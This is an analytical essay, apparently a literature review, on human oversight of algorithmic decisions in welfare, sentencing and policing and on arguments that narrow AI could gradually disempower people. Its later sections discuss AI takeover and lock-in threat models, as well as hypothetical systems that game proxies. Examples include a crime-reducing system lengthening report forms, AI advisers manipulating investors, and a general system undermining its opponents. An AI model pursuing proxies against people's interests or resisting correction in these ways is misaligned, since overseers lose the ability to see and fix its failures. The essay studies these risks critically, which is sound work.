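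Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, seldom changed a decision to match an algorithm's risk score, partly because they thought the score did not account for context. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of the workers' discussions. The workers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones, and they did not object in principle to using an algorithm.

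*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they remained lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. The hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. The judges kept their discretion, and this reduced the tool's benefit to the state.

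Professionals may also use discretion where it is harder to see. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, observed a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court. Staff in both resisted the new tools, for example by dragging their feet or obscuring the data. Where the tools came into use, they tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. The Polish clerk who picks an interview answer to get the profile she wants does something similar. An unemployed person can appeal against an override more easily than against an option the clerk chose from a menu.

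In Poland, discretion also moved upwards, from local job centres to the labour ministry. The centres had been independent of the ministry since 2000. Just before the reform, about 90 per cent of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for help, but the centres had places for few of them, so local staff largely chose who got one. The ministry could not order staff to choose differently, but it could change the law and design their software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the program with the legislation behind it and found differences well beyond what programming required. Bovens and Zouridis had expected system designers to gain power in such cases, but in Poland ministry officials made many of the important choices themselves, out of public view. They didn't need machine learning to do this, since the program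 was a simple set of rules.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most of the evidence contradicts. The policies also do harm, because officials who would hesitate to use a doubtful algorithm on its own feel safe using it when a person oversees it.

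Green's best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing. The court worried that the score might be biased or inaccurate, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to consult it. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and then its errors matter. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

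An agency can also change its description of an algorithm to suit the audience. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

One could reply that Green makes reviewers look worse than they are. Much of the research on automation bias comes from laboratories, and the Allegheny staff and Colorado social workers did better than he would predict. But he could point out that these were professionals with their own information, whereas many policies require only that a person be present. A second reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Mr Hale may want someone to hear him out and answer for the decision, even if she is no more likely than the program to get it right. This justifies giving him a hearing, but hardly a reviewer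 who never speaks to him.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human review works, and then obtain public approval. He does not want to remove reviewers and leave the algorithm in charge. His proposal would put the burden of justification on the people who choose the system, but it would also depend on their honesty. Australia's Cabinet, for example, received a misleading submission on Robodebt.

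### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect a technological system in a similar way, by taking the blame when it fails even though she had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts dwelt on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also points to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

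Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the operators. The police chief said the investigation had been sloppy and facial recognition had not failed, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the suppliers were responsible for its use.

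But the detective could have investigated more thoroughly, as Green accepts, and a rule that never blamed operators would give them less reason to check. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), people held accountable for their accuracy showed less automation bias. Blame is fairer when the reviewer had a real chance to find the mistake, as a detective with days to check an alibi did. A clerk who must clear 200 refusals before lunch has no real chance to find mistakes, and her employer should answer for most of those she misses.

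### What the law guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but must then let them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, with its own safeguards.

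Under official guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an employer or agency cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", such as by having someone press "confirm". Reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The consultation paper acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. Green writes that some guidance treats constant agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. If regulators relied on that test, the override rate could become a target, and an office could meet it by reversing a few refusals at random.

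In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that scores people for others can therefore fall under Article 22 even if someone at the lender signs the refusal. The judgment extends the article's reach but doesn't give the person who signs more time or better information.

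The EU's AI Act sets a more detailed duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act may not cover simple programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it could exclude a points table like Poland's, whereas Article 22 applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

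The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. EU member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human will then have to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and must protect them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing so. A worker can ask for an explanation, discuss it with a human contact and request a review. The platform must reply to that request within two weeks.

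| What a reviewer needs | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | "Necessary support" only | Enough staff |
| Information the system lacks | The person's own view, in contract and consent cases | Knowledge of the system, not the case | The worker's account, through a contact person |
| Authority | Yes, through the guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty for disagreeing | No | No | Yes |
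| Retained skill | Competence, through the guidelines | Competence and training | Competence and training |

Only the directive deals with the fear that Polish clerks described, but it protects reviewers at platforms, not those in job centres. Each law requires some form of competence, but none requires reviewers to keep deciding cases unaided so that they stay competent.

California addressed the same problem in September 2026 with a law against firing workers by AI alone. Such a ban ensures that a person has authority over the outcome, but it doesn't in itself give that person time, protection or anything to consider besides the software's output. A legislature can add to the ban by requiring the reviewer to gather other relevant evidence, such as managers' evaluations and the worker's personnel file. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would have required this when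 an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

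## The argument that narrow systems can disempower people

A clerk who must confirm 200 refusals before lunch has little discretion left. That doesn't necessarily mean that she, the claimants or the country have also lost power, because people hand decisions to others all the time and often gain by it. Some writers on AI risk argue that a whole society could gradually lose control of its future as institutions let machines pursue measurable goals. They mostly have more capable systems in mind than one that sorts late forms, but several steps in their argument would also apply to very simple software.

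### What counts as losing power

A person has power over someone else if he can get her to do things she otherwise wouldn't, and power to do things if he is capable of a broad range of actions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses this distinction to define three kinds of disempowerment. Domination occurs when one party has illegitimate power over another. Incapacitation is a loss of power to do things, in particular to build a good life by finding food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement occurs when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

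Power over people doesn't always disempower them. In an example Bales borrows, a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it. One person can also gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while her patients also become able to do more. More capable machines therefore don't necessarily reduce what people can do.

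On a smaller scale, these terms fit Mr Hale's refusal. The benefits office has power over him whether Marta or a program decides his case. This power looks illegitimate if the office can use it without responding to his interests, as it can when nobody will hear about the stairs. If the refusal makes him lose his home, it also incapacitates him. But voters have not lost their say, because they can still change the law on late forms.

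Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power. He thinks they are more likely to disenfranchise humanity if they have broad goals, such as making as much money as possible by any means and at any time. A system whose only goal is to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would gain little from controlling civilisation. But in his footnotes he allows that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to, much as locusts that each eat a little can strip a whole area. This is the possibility that matters most for narrow AI, though he leaves it aside because working out how so many systems interact would take a paper of its own.

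Counting how much people use AI is not enough to measure disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. Having many options doesn't guarantee power either. Someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons has gained very little. The post suggests asking whether people can still predict what a system will do, and whether they approve its decisions without checking them. Marta's managers could test whether she checks decisions by slipping ten plainly wrong refusals into her queue and counting how many she reverses. A commenter adds that this test would miss an institution that correctly identifies a failure but responds slowly, or not at all, because it fears liability.

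Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to restore it. People in such a state might be alive and prosperous. Delegating decisions does not by itself produce this state, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the system.

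A claim that a system disempowers people is therefore incomplete until it specifies who loses influence, over which decisions, and whether they could regain it. Marta has lost her say over late forms, but a new manager could give it back next month. A society's permanent loss of control over its future would be very different, and inferring it from cases like Marta's would require much more argument.

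### You get what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to replace the usual image of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious machine suddenly takes over. Half of the post is about AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves, which would require a detailed understanding of the world. The other half, "You get what you measure", describes a slower loss of control that might not require such an understanding.

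In Christiano's example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep using the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, because no quick result shows whether the help has succeeded. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
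|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving someone's reported satisfaction with life | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

Christiano expects machine learning to make the goals on the left much easier to achieve, and institutions to use it that way. A police force, for example, would use it to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. This might improve policing at first, but eventually it would mean hiding failures and pressuring people not to complain. For a while, people would notice such problems and correct the measures. But Christiano thinks the arrangement would become too complicated for human reasoning to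 correct, and that millions of systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large attempt to fix it. People might never all agree at one time that something had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Measurable goals are easier to optimise than goals that are hard to measure, and machine learning widens the gap.
2. Institutions adopt whatever scores well on their measures.
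3. Decisions therefore pass from people to systems.
4. The measures and people's real interests come apart.
5. By the time this is clear, people cannot undo the change.

Christiano did not limit the argument to narrow AI. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, by an author who helped coin the term in a 2025 paper, comes closer to doing so. It observes that customer service scripts and standard operating procedures are cheap and reliable partly because they limit people's power to decide, and that metrics bring more and more of life under control but inevitably leave out things that matter. It says all this "can happen even with stupid AI".

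The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think it only about 33 per cent likely that all five are true. The premises also have to hold on the same scale. If a hospital's waiting-time target causes patients to lose their sight, that supports the fourth premise for a hospital, but it shows little about a country's ability to govern itself.

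### Whether machine learning favours measurable goals

Tobias Baumann asked Christiano why AI would make matters worse when organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI in general need not have this weakness.

Testing more leaflets can widen the gap between winning votes and helping people decide, though not in proportion to the effort. Suppose a campaign tests leaflets for Alice, whose effects on her vote follow a normal distribution and can be measured exactly. Suppose also that a leaflet's power to win votes is unrelated to how well it helps people decide. The best of 10 leaflets will on average win votes about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If a program writes and tests 10,000, the best will be about 3.9 standard deviations better.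 Nobody can quickly score leaflets on how well they help people decide, so on that measure the chosen leaflet will on average be no better than a typical one, however many the campaign tests. A thousand times as many leaflets therefore makes the gap about two and a half times as wide.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by Grue_Slinky, questions the focus on measurability because deep learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data. Economists can measure a country's GDP every year, but this gives them at most a few hundred figures, far too few to train a deep learning system. Machine learning might therefore advance microeconomics faster than macroeconomics, even though both study things that people can measure. Grue_Slinky suspects that any of these weaknesses could be the basis for an equally worrying story.

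The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that he expected deep learning to overcome most of them eventually. He also expected it to learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure, but he thought this was the ability it was most likely to lack.

Christiano's focus is easier to defend for narrow systems. A program trained to predict a single label cannot work out that its designers meant something else. The American hospital software accurately predicted costs, and nothing in its task could have led it to predict illness instead. Institutions also judge their staff by what they can measure, so managers and machines will tend to neglect the same things. Managers have no similar reason to prefer problems that come with a lot of data.

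The GDP example shows that "measurable" is too loose a word, because Christiano's point concerns goals that someone can measure easily over short periods, so that a system can learn from many attempts. Engagement with social media posts fits this description well, and the Twitter study is good evidence of a gap between what one product optimised and what its users wanted. Nobody has measured whether such gaps have widened across society.

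### Whether institutions keep what scores well

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) illustrates the second premise with American police departments that use predictive algorithms biased against people of colour. The departments have crime targets and limited budgets, and an algorithm costs less than hiring staff to think about fairness. A police chief might recognise the problem and still keep the algorithm, because without it reported crime could rise and damage his career.

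Commenting on the post, Shah doubted that this was an example of anything going wrong. Someone who could choose freely and considered the long term might still prefer a biased algorithm, with less crime at lower cost, to biased people, with more crime at higher cost. Clarke accepted this but added that the decision should take account of the risk that the algorithm becomes entrenched or sets a precedent for others. Shah's point applies widely, and adopting an algorithm is not in itself a sign of trouble. For example, a court that adopts a bail score because it predicts misconduct better than most judges may be serving the public well.

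Grue_Slinky thinks that people soon stop using methods that serve them badly. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky thinks people normally apply a new technique too widely, then find out where it fails and stop using it there, rarely causing harm on a large scale.

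Dantzig had advantages that institutions often lack. The answer was absurd, he would have had to drink the vinegar himself, and he could abandon the plan without asking anyone. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a false debt looked much like a genuine one. The people who received false debts had no say in the formula, and senior officials judged the scheme by how much money it saved. Australia abandoned the formula, as Grue_Slinky would predict, but only after about four years.

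The second premise is therefore true of some institutions for some years. Others give less weight to a good score. Virginia's judges, for example, relied less on their sentencing scores over time.

### Whether decisions leave human hands

Shah replied to the vinegar story that history has hardly any precedent for Christiano's scenario, because the scenario applies only where AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy; he imagined more than 90 per cent. If he is right, it is harder to dismiss the scenario by pointing to earlier technologies, but also harder to support it with bail scores and benefit systems. Such cases can show how one step in the scenario might work, but not that a society has begun to lose control.

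In most of these cases, decisions passed from some people to others. Dutch grants officers lost discretion to system designers, and staff in Polish job centres lost it to the labour ministry. Marta loses it to whoever decided that the program should refuse a claim nine days late, and that person can still change the rule. Workers and claimants may well lose influence this way, but society as a whole loses it only if the people at the top do too.

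Christiano expects that they will. He imagines investors in increasingly profitable companies trying to use their money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Legislators would pass laws that seemed to solve problems, but would become less able to see what the problems were. The closest example so far may be Australia's Cabinet, which officials misled about Robodebt without using software to do it.

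It is hard to picture single-task systems running 90 per cent of an economy by themselves. Thousands of them could set prices, approve loans and schedule shifts, but someone would have to connect their work and handle cases that none of them covered. If people did this, they would keep a good deal of influence, though perhaps without understanding the whole system.

How well they understood it would depend on what the systems replaced. Shah expected AI to take over individual people's jobs, leaving institutions about as easy to understand as they are now. Clarke had imagined it replacing whole institutions, but came to think that Shah's picture fitted Christiano's scenario better. Clarke still suspected that competition would favour new kinds of institution that were harder to understand. Another commenter pointed out that replacing even one person can make decisions harder to understand.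 A newspaper editor can explain why she put a story on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

Plenty of evidence shows that automated procedures take decisions away from workers within an office or a programme, but none of it shows that humans have lost control of a society's main decisions.

### When measures and interests come apart

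Measures don't always fail badly. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, optimising a proxy eventually reduced the true reward in only about a fifth of experiments. Christiano's argument holds only if measures fail in many parts of society and the damage outweighs what people gain from them.

Clarke compares two cases to show how much the outcome can vary. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, influences officers' pay and promotion. According to a podcast that Clarke cites, New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent in one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 per cent. If both figures are right and the original records were complete, the statistics left out two of every three crimes that still occurred. Police also targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders in order to raise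 their activity figures. Although crime fell even by the officers' account, Clarke thinks the pressure to improve the figures may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, because other successful policies began at the same time.

Clarke's other case is the pressure on academics to publish, which lowers the value of some research. But universities still produce a lot of important work, and nobody has an obviously better system.

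Human values might be simpler than they look. In a comment on Christiano's post, Jan Kulveit suggested that they could combine fairly measurable goals with a complex understanding of the world. If so, proxies might be able to represent what people care about, though Kulveit was unsure and thought further optimisation might still break the connection between the two. His suggestion gives little reason for optimism about narrow systems, because they have the measurable goals without the understanding.

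Donald Hobson's comment on the same post considers systems much closer to narrow AI, which learn by trial and error and cannot act outside their task. If one controls a city's traffic lights, it may send drivers round in circles because moving cars don't count as a jam, but it will not hack into another city's lights. If one is used to reduce crime figures, it may make the crime report form longer so that fewer people complete it. Hobson expects people to notice such tricks quickly and change the system, repeatedly if necessary. He concludes that the results would be no worse aligned with human interests than modern capitalism.

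People might notice the longer form, but they also have to want to change it. A police chief under pressure to reduce reported crime may be happy with a form that nobody finishes. Mr Hale's form, which gave him nowhere to mention the stairs, could have stayed in use for years because it saved the office money.

Even people who accept Christiano's story disagree about how bad the result would be. Shah pictured a future in which everyone alive had a great life but little control over the future. When he described this to about six people interested in AI safety, he found that they had all pictured a world worse to live in than the present one. Christiano has written that AI would probably increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem is their share of influence over the future. In Bales's terms, people would suffer disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

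This makes the fourth premise difficult to test. Death rates and well-being surveys can show whether a policy is harming people, but both could improve while people lost influence. The evidence from hospitals, schools and benefits offices mostly concerns harm to particular groups, such as eye patients or people with irregular earnings. It supports the premise for those groups but doesn't establish it for a whole society.

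### Whether this has already happened

Grue_Slinky also objected that there was no sign of Christiano's scenario. Institutions were already using a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s, so if the problem was supposed to appear gradually, its early stages should have been visible. Shah replied that AI had so far had only a very minor effect on the economy. He also thought that concern about biased algorithms was early evidence of the problem, because nobody can measure whether an algorithm is fair.

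Most American employers now screen applicants with AI, so missing evidence is harder to explain away. Shah's point about fairness is also only partly right. Researchers measured a racial gap in the hospital software once they could compare its scores with patients' health records. Some kinds of unfairness have no such measure, but others are sometimes called hard to measure only because nobody has yet paid for the work.

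Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had nearly the opposite reaction. In a comment on Christiano's post, he asked whether it predicted a catastrophe or described current events. He thought the problem had already been "quite bad" before machine learning, and that existing systems had made it much worse. He believed civilisation had little ability left to achieve anything it could not measure in a short feedback loop.

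If Mowshowitz is right, the early steps of the argument don't depend on general-purpose AI, since the systems around him in 2019 were mostly narrow. They don't depend on machine learning either, and getting rid of machine learning would return people to a situation that was already quite bad. His view also makes the fifth premise less certain, because if institutions have long followed measurable goals, the times people changed course are evidence that they can.

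He probably underestimates what people can still achieve. The Dutch parliament changed its benefits law in 2020 to allow for hardship, and the EU has required delivery platforms to let workers discuss decisions with a human contact. Legislators agreed to both changes even though nobody could establish their value in a short feedback loop.

*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* similarly suggests that the process may already be under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, but acknowledges that this makes it unclear how far back to trace it. A claim that fits every period is difficult to test. A more useful version would name a decision that some group used to influence and show that the group lost its influence after an institution adopted a particular measure or system. Robodebt is an example, because people who received false debts lost the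 chance to explain their earnings to an officer before the debts were issued.

### Five ways to get stuck

If people can correct their mistakes, the first four premises describe a harmful problem but not a permanent loss of power. So far, people have often corrected them. Australia ended Robodebt and began repaying the money, and Montana replaced its vague speed law within a few years. Robodebt ended too late for some of the people it harmed, but the institutions could still change.

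Carl Shulman doubts that a society could stay only partly under human control for long. In an exchange with Christiano, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as Facebook's maximising of clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such problems, he argued, they would eventually lose nearly all control. His argument that people would use AI to fix these problems assumes capable AI. A program that scores late forms cannot help design its replacement, so people would have to correct narrow systems themselves, as they have done so far.

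Clarke describes five mechanisms that could prevent correction and lead to lock-in, a state in which people can no longer reverse an arrangement without sacrificing more than they can bear. Some of these mechanisms work just as well with single-task systems as with more capable ones.

**Short-term incentives.** Suppose that ten insurers can each adopt software that refuses more claims. An insurer that adopts it gains 3 whatever the others do, but its refusals reduce trust in insurance and cost each of the other nine 1. If all ten adopt it, each gains 3 and loses 9, so each ends up worse off by 6. A printed table could do the software's job, so this mechanism applies fully to narrow AI. A regulator with power over all ten insurers can still stop them from using the software. Countries have no such regulator, and Christiano expects any country that slows AI to fall behind economically and militarily.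 That is plausible for AI that runs most of an economy, but a country that stopped automatically refusing late forms would lose only the program's savings.

**Regulatory capture.** People who profit from a system may use their money to prevent regulation. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019 although it knew of problems with data protection and misinformation in the 2016 election. This influence depends on the firm's wealth rather than the intelligence of its software, and a narrow system can be very profitable. Lobbying can delay a law for years, though it doesn't by itself prevent a later legislature from passing one.

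**Genuine ambiguity.** People who defend a system can point to figures that are improving, because the system is optimising them. Those who object may have only a vague sense that things could be better. This happened with the English hospital targets, where no AI was involved. Outsiders can reduce the ambiguity by collecting figures that the institution doesn't control, such as the survey of English emergency patients. Clarke fears that AI will make agreement harder by spreading misinformation, which can divide the attention of people trying to understand the problem even if it convinces no one. But sometimes a system is beneficial on balance, and then the ambiguity helps to keep it in use.

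**Dependency and lost skills.** Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would make humanity's future worse. People would try to modify the network or discredit the research, but they would be very unlikely to give electricity up. Electricity has no intelligence, so this kind of dependency requires only a technology that supports almost everything else, not general-purpose AI. A benefits office whose staff no longer know how to judge late forms can hire someone from an office where staff still do. If every office automated at the same time and the experienced staff retired, nobody would be left to teach their replacements, and recovery would take much longer.

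Clarke expects dependency to be especially strong in Christiano's scenario because the economy no longer needs most people's work. Shah agrees that dependency and opposition from the systems are the two most important mechanisms. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* questions whether losing skills necessarily leads to total disempowerment. Even if the disputed Polish colonoscopy study is right, it concerns a skill that doctors could presumably practise again.

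**Opposition from the systems.** The AI's capabilities matter most here. Clarke imagines an automated police service whose task is to minimise the number of complaints before the end of the day. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system could divide its opponents, cut funding for research into alternatives or undermine the leaders of a movement against it. With narrow systems, people would have to provide most of the organised opposition, as Australian officials did when they misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

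Systems trained to maximise clicks may be the one exception. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that they make people's political views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. If so, a single-task system could change the people who would have to object to it, without any plan to do so. The evidence for this is weak, since the large experiments on Facebook and Instagram did not find that feed ranking made people dislike the other side more.

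### Farming and the loss of New Zealand

Clarke looks for precedents in which these mechanisms have already caused lock-in. Climate change is an imperfect one because, although competition, lobbying and doubt delayed action, the lasting damage comes from physical changes to the climate. The colonisation of New Zealand is closer to Christiano's scenario. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns and tools, because those without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to get more land.

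Shah thought this example was surprisingly close to how he would expect AI to take control. But the example applies poorly to narrow AI, because its later stages depended on people who could plan, deceive and fight. A single-task system can't switch from trade to conquest when trade stops serving its purpose.

Agriculture is a better comparison. Clarke argues that it may have made life worse on average for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. Farming communities could feed more people, and they used their numbers to displace hunter-gatherers. Crops have no intentions and nobody had to deceive the farmers into staying, but after some generations they could not go back, because there were too many of them to live by hunting and gathering and they had probably lost many of the necessary skills.

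Lock-in therefore doesn't require an intelligent opponent. But farming gave communities such an advantage that those without it struggled to survive, and those that farmed could not go a single season without the food it supplied. Narrow AI would have to become about as useful and as hard to replace before it could trap a society in the same way, and no benefits program, bail score or feed ranking is close to being either.

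## Whether the loss depends on general capability

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies may stop needing people, the reverse of farming, which trapped people because they came to need it. The paper is about AI that can do most kinds of human work, which a program for scoring late forms cannot do. Their argument is therefore a good place to look for losses that narrow AI can't cause.

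### Why governments and companies serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but also simply because institutions need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions serving human interests, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

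Oil states give a rough idea of what happens when rulers depend less on their citizens. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and political scientists have found that citizens of these states take less part in politics, while rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But even these rulers need soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI that could replace soldiers, clerks and most other workers would remove that limit too.

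Companies would find it hard to avoid replacing staff with AI, because those that kept their staff would lose business to those that didn't. The winners could spend their profits on influencing governments. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but have less and less control over what happens, and a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Neither outcome requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities or power-seeking AI.

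Being needed can't be the only reason institutions look after people, though. Mr Hale, who is recovering from an operation, pays little tax and has no labour to withhold, yet the benefits office supports him, as governments support millions of pensioners. He does have a vote, and workers may favour benefits because they expect to be ill or old one day. Law and sympathy can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while most other people work. Nobody knows whether that protection would last if hardly anyone worked.

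### What single-task systems leave in place

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. A calculator adds the figures, but someone has to know which figures to add. Narrow AI mostly continues this pattern. Marta's risk score cannot phone Mr Hale or defend a refusal before a tribunal. Suppose her office employs 100 people and a scoring system replaces 60. The remaining 40 can still stop payments by walking out, perhaps more easily than before, since each now handles more cases. The other 60 have lost their leverage over this office, but other employers still need workers.

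This protects the workforce as a whole much better than it protects any particular worker. When Dutch grants officers lost their jobs to form processors in the 1980s, the continued demand for workers in other occupations, such as baking, did not help them.

The protection could also end before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which machines take over tasks one by one until none is left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse while some tasks still require human workers. One possible explanation is that cheap machine work initially makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too many displaced workers compete for them.

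The loss could happen without any single system being general. If thousands of specialised programs together covered nearly every job, employers would need people as little as if one program did them all. But someone would have to build each program and handle the tasks that none of them covered. A system that could learn a new job by itself would remove much of that work, which is the main reason general capability matters to the argument.

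### Whether people had already lost control

Bureaucracies and corporations were arguably disempowering people long before AI. A government can pursue economic growth for decades while the gains go mostly to the rich, and many people will still end up better off than their grandparents despite having little control over the system. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues are too generous in describing today's institutions as fairly well aligned with what people want, and AI would only continue an old trend.

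Before AI, institutions had to rely on people. A corporation could do only what it could persuade its employees to do, and some of them might report a crime or refuse to commit one. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Lipsky, make the same point about the state, whose officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. AI could end this dependence, which a manual of procedures could only reduce.

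Robodebt suggests that the difference is smaller than it sounds, since managers ignored their staff's objections without help from AI. But some of those staff later gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which would have had fewer witnesses if software had done all their work.

### Ordinary harms that add up

The argument about dependence concerns AI that works well, whereas Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) is more concerned with AI that goes wrong in many places at once. On her accumulative account, smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This can happen without any machine seizing control. She compares it to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

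Narrow AI can cause many of the harms she lists, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the spread of false information. Trading programs show how such harms might interact. If each program sells when the price falls, one mistaken sale can set off a second, which lowers the price further and sets off a third. This can happen even if the programs can do nothing except respond to prices.

Kasirzadeh's account holds only if harms weaken society's ability to repair itself, which many separate harms may not do. The biased American hospital software and the Twitter ranking each did damage, but neither made the other harder to fix. Her illustration of how harms could weaken that ability relies on much more capable systems. It is set in 2040, when AI agents run much of daily life and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI also helps private laboratories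 make deadlier pathogens, and the final shock is an AI-driven attack on power grids across three continents.

Under the accumulative account, narrow systems could therefore contribute to a catastrophe, but the account does not show that they would be enough to cause one. It also describes a different loss, because people would lack electricity and food after a collapse, whereas in the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they would have plenty of both but little influence.

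### Whether people would put up with it

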